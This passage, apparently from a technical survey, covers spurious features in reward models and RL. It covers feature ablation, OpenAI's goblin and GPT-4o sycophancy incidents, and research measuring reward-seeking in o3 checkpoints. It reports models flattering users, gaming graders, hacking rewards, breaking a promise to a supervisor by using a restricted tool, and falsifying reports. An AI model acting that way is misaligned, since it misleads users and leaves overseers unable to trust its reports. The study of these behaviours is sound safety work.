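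Using the autoencoder's own direction for the attribute improved accuracy on three tests by about half a point each, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points for the direction in which the representation varies together with the attribute. The second direction comes from the same covariance calculation as LEACE, so the autoencoder seems more useful here for measuring an attribute than for removing it.

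Combining several edits raised the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain was on a style-conflict test set built from human preference data, where average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The table compares policies trained on the original and edited versions of one reward model.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
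| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edits made both policies briefer and less sycophantic without lowering quality, as graded by Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison doesn't include the policies' stated confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

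### Wrong labels and scattered concepts

Inspecting features only helps if people interpret them correctly. One of the features that Sun and colleagues switched off had an automatic description, written by GPT-4o-mini, about sections "highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The passages that activated it most strongly show that it detects the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown. An inspector who trusted the description might have kept the feature as a sign of informative content. Checking the passages, as Marks and colleagues did, catches this kind of error. They also checked what changes when a feature is switched off, which gives further protection because a feature can respond to one thing and affect another.

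A concept can also be spread over many features. Marks and colleagues had to switch off 55 features to remove most of the effect of gender, and Fein and colleagues note that some reward models encode a single bias along several directions. Removing more of them may therefore be necessary, but each removal risks losing something useful. Retraining afterwards can repair some of the damage, as it did in the biographies experiment.

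### When removal takes useful information too

The right amount of removal differs between networks. Sun and colleagues chose formatting features on one reward model and switched them off in another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on Normal pairs, where formatting can't help, fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. When they chose the features on Tulu itself, Normal accuracy barely changed, but Hard accuracy reached only 44.2%.

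Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured for an answer and whether the model could identify the correct answer. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, removing only half of the component along each direction kept the correlation at 0.35. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples to choose how much to remove, even if finding the directions took very few.

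They found no strength that worked well for sycophancy. On questions that the five reward models got right when the user suggested nothing, the models favoured a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Training on ties can have the same problem.

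## ChatGPT's goblins and other features the reward signal itself favours

Researchers had planted most of the spurious features in the earlier cases or knew roughly where to look for them, but the goblins appeared in ChatGPT unplanned. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in harmless metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

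GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in mentions of goblins, most of which came from one of the personalities that ChatGPT's users could choose. This personality, called Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Nerdy's instructions, which called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, explain part of the difference. But mentions had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

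### Scores for answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Without this matching, a dataset with many fantasy stories could have made these words appear to raise scores just because stories score highly.

One reward signal stood out, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (The figure counts datasets, not answers, and gives no idea of how large the advantage was.)

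The comparison holds the task fixed but not the rest of the answer. An answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. OpenAI thinks it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors themselves, which would make them a swaying feature. If the signal rewarded only playfulness, and goblins tended to appear in playful answers, they were coincidental. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful metaphor and scoring the answer again would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

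### From one personality to the rest

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. All the personalities share one network, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can easily make it more likely in the others.

Reusing the model's outputs as training data then spread the habit. Some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so the model wrote about goblins more often, and some of its answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning. Training on those answers reinforced the word without any reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, as well as too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality,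 yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, to avoid creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". These remedies change the reward, the data or the prompt, and OpenAI reports no edit to the model's representation. It also published a command that removes the instruction and allows the goblin references to return in Codex.

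### What might have caught the word beforehand

Counterfactual pairs, linear erasure and penalties on a named feature all require knowing which feature to remove. OpenAI knew which word to look for by the time of the audit, but these methods could have helped only after somebody became suspicious. An information bottleneck doesn't require that knowledge, but it would have kept the goblins because they predicted the reward. Comparing environments is no more promising, because the bonus for playfulness probably varied between datasets, as the bonus for goblins did, and a penalty strict enough to remove one might well have removed the other.

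RRM adds training pairs in which neither answer addresses the prompt and labels them as ties, which reduces the reward for any feature that differs between the two answers. But if one answer in 1,000 contains a goblin, only about 20 of 10,000 random ties would have a goblin in exactly one answer, so few of them would reduce the reward for goblins. The ties would also discourage playfulness, because a reader can recognise it without seeing the prompt.

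SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features that contribute most to a network's output, would have had a better chance if the Nerdy signal came from a network, because a goblin feature is easy to recognise. But the feature would have had to rank among the top contributors, and the inspector would have had to decide that goblins weren't the "playful use of language" that the instructions asked for.

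A cruder check is the most likely to catch these features. A developer can count every word in the policy's answers before and after a training run, list the words whose counts grew most, and run OpenAI's same-task comparison on each of them before release. This extends Lamparth and colleagues' advice to optimise a policy and track several features of its answers. Someone would still have to separate spurious words such as "goblin" from the words that were supposed to become more common.

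### When users' approval becomes the reward

OpenAI could drop the Nerdy signal without losing much, but a year earlier it had trouble with users' ratings, a signal that is much harder to do without. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its follow-up, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

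Agreement is a swaying feature here, because users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. More ratings would only have confirmed this preference, since most raters share it. The tests before release also missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained on users' approval. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model.

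Dropping the thumbs ratings wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also learn sycophancy from preference data in which no answer gives in to the user.

### A feature that predicts reward everywhere

Goblins and flattery are properties of an answer, but a capable model can also represent facts about its situation, such as what its grader will reward. The grader is whatever process scores the output, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. A model that acts on what it expects the grader to reward is called a reward-seeker. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, while stray metadata described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

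Suppose the grader rewards what the designers want in 98% of tasks in one training environment and 90% in another.

| Policy | Average reward, first environment | Average reward, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the designers want | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Does what the grader rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Invariant risk minimization would keep the grader's preference, because it predicts reward equally well in both environments, and would penalise the intended feature. In CoinRun, moving the coin also moved the reward and exposed the wrong goal, but no training level can separate what the grader rewards from the reward itself. Choosing levels by regret fails for the same reason, since a policy that always earns the maximum reward has no regret on any level.

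A grader that makes fewer mistakes narrows the gap between the rows. If it never made mistakes, the two policies would behave identically in training, so the data could not favour either.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to measure this, because models may treat the statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

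Their method changes the belief through training instead:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for instance, OpenAI's grader rewards Python code with list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) and users prefer explicit loops.
2. A language model expands each of the two preferences into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. These cover what the grader or the users want, never how AI models behave, so the trained model can't simply copy the behaviour.
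3. One copy of the model trains on these documents, and a second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and a program counts how often each uses comprehensions.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

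A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader. To compare features, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The method gives the grader and a second party conflicting preferences because changing one belief was not enough to identify a reward-seeker. In a preliminary test, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that serves users could look like a reward-seeker in the same way if the documents described only one preference.

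To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. This version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less. This agreed with Redwood's view of how deeply each model had internalised reward hacking.

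### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three questions of style, tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between other parties, such as users and the EU, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

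The researchers also tested honesty. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the two are swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
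|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The large change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both made honesty more prominent. The gap between the two rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

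The researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed property of the documents favours one party. In some environments the models seldom recalled the new beliefs, which would tend to make the gaps too small. The results come from particular tasks and unfinished checkpoints, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Whether the feature can be removed

Some evidence suggests that there is a representation to remove. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which linear classifiers could predict from the network's activations whether an environment was easy to exploit for reward. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither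 the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

But if removing the feature lowers reward, further training favours rebuilding it from the remaining directions. The feature also overlaps with legitimate information. For example, a software test shows what will earn reward, and often what the user wants too.

The usual alternative is to penalise bad behaviour wherever it appears. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may only correct the model's belief about what the grader rewards in that setting. The promise-breaking checkpoint could learn that this grader rewards honesty and become honest there, but still do whatever it believes the grader rewards elsewhere. Their measure can help show whether the model's behaviour has become less dependent on such beliefs, because it involves changing the belief and testing whether the behaviour changes too.

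### Why some traits spread in training

The replicator equation of evolutionary biology gives a first approximation to how a trait spreads. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a share $p$ of answers has the trait, the change per update is roughly

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

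where the last bracket is the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. Take $\eta = 0.1$ and a steady advantage of 0.1 for answers with a goblin. Each update then raises the odds of a goblin by about 1%, and 300 updates multiply them by 20, from one answer in 1,000 to about one in 50.

The difference in average reward includes the effect of everything that tends to appear with the trait. Mentions of goblins could become more common because they tend to appear in playful answers, even if the word itself didn't raise the reward. The equation also leaves out how the mentions spread to other personalities, where the Nerdy reward didn't apply.

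On December 3, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Debate about these pressures has mostly relied on qualitative arguments, and a common set of measurements would let researchers test them against each other. The team, which included co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework across different training pipelines and models. The practical aim is to find and change the pressure behind a misaligned trait, as OpenAI eventually did with the Nerdy reward, instead of suppressing the trait after it has spread.

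Variety in the training tasks may push a model towards reward-seeking. A habit such as adding a particular check to code earns reward only on some tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on nearly all of them. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training environments makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. More varied levels stopped the CoinRun agent from running past the coin, but by this argument more varied training could make reward-seeking more likely.

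Evidence from other models is still scarce. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One course project isn't conclusive, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, but the result suggests that this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker.
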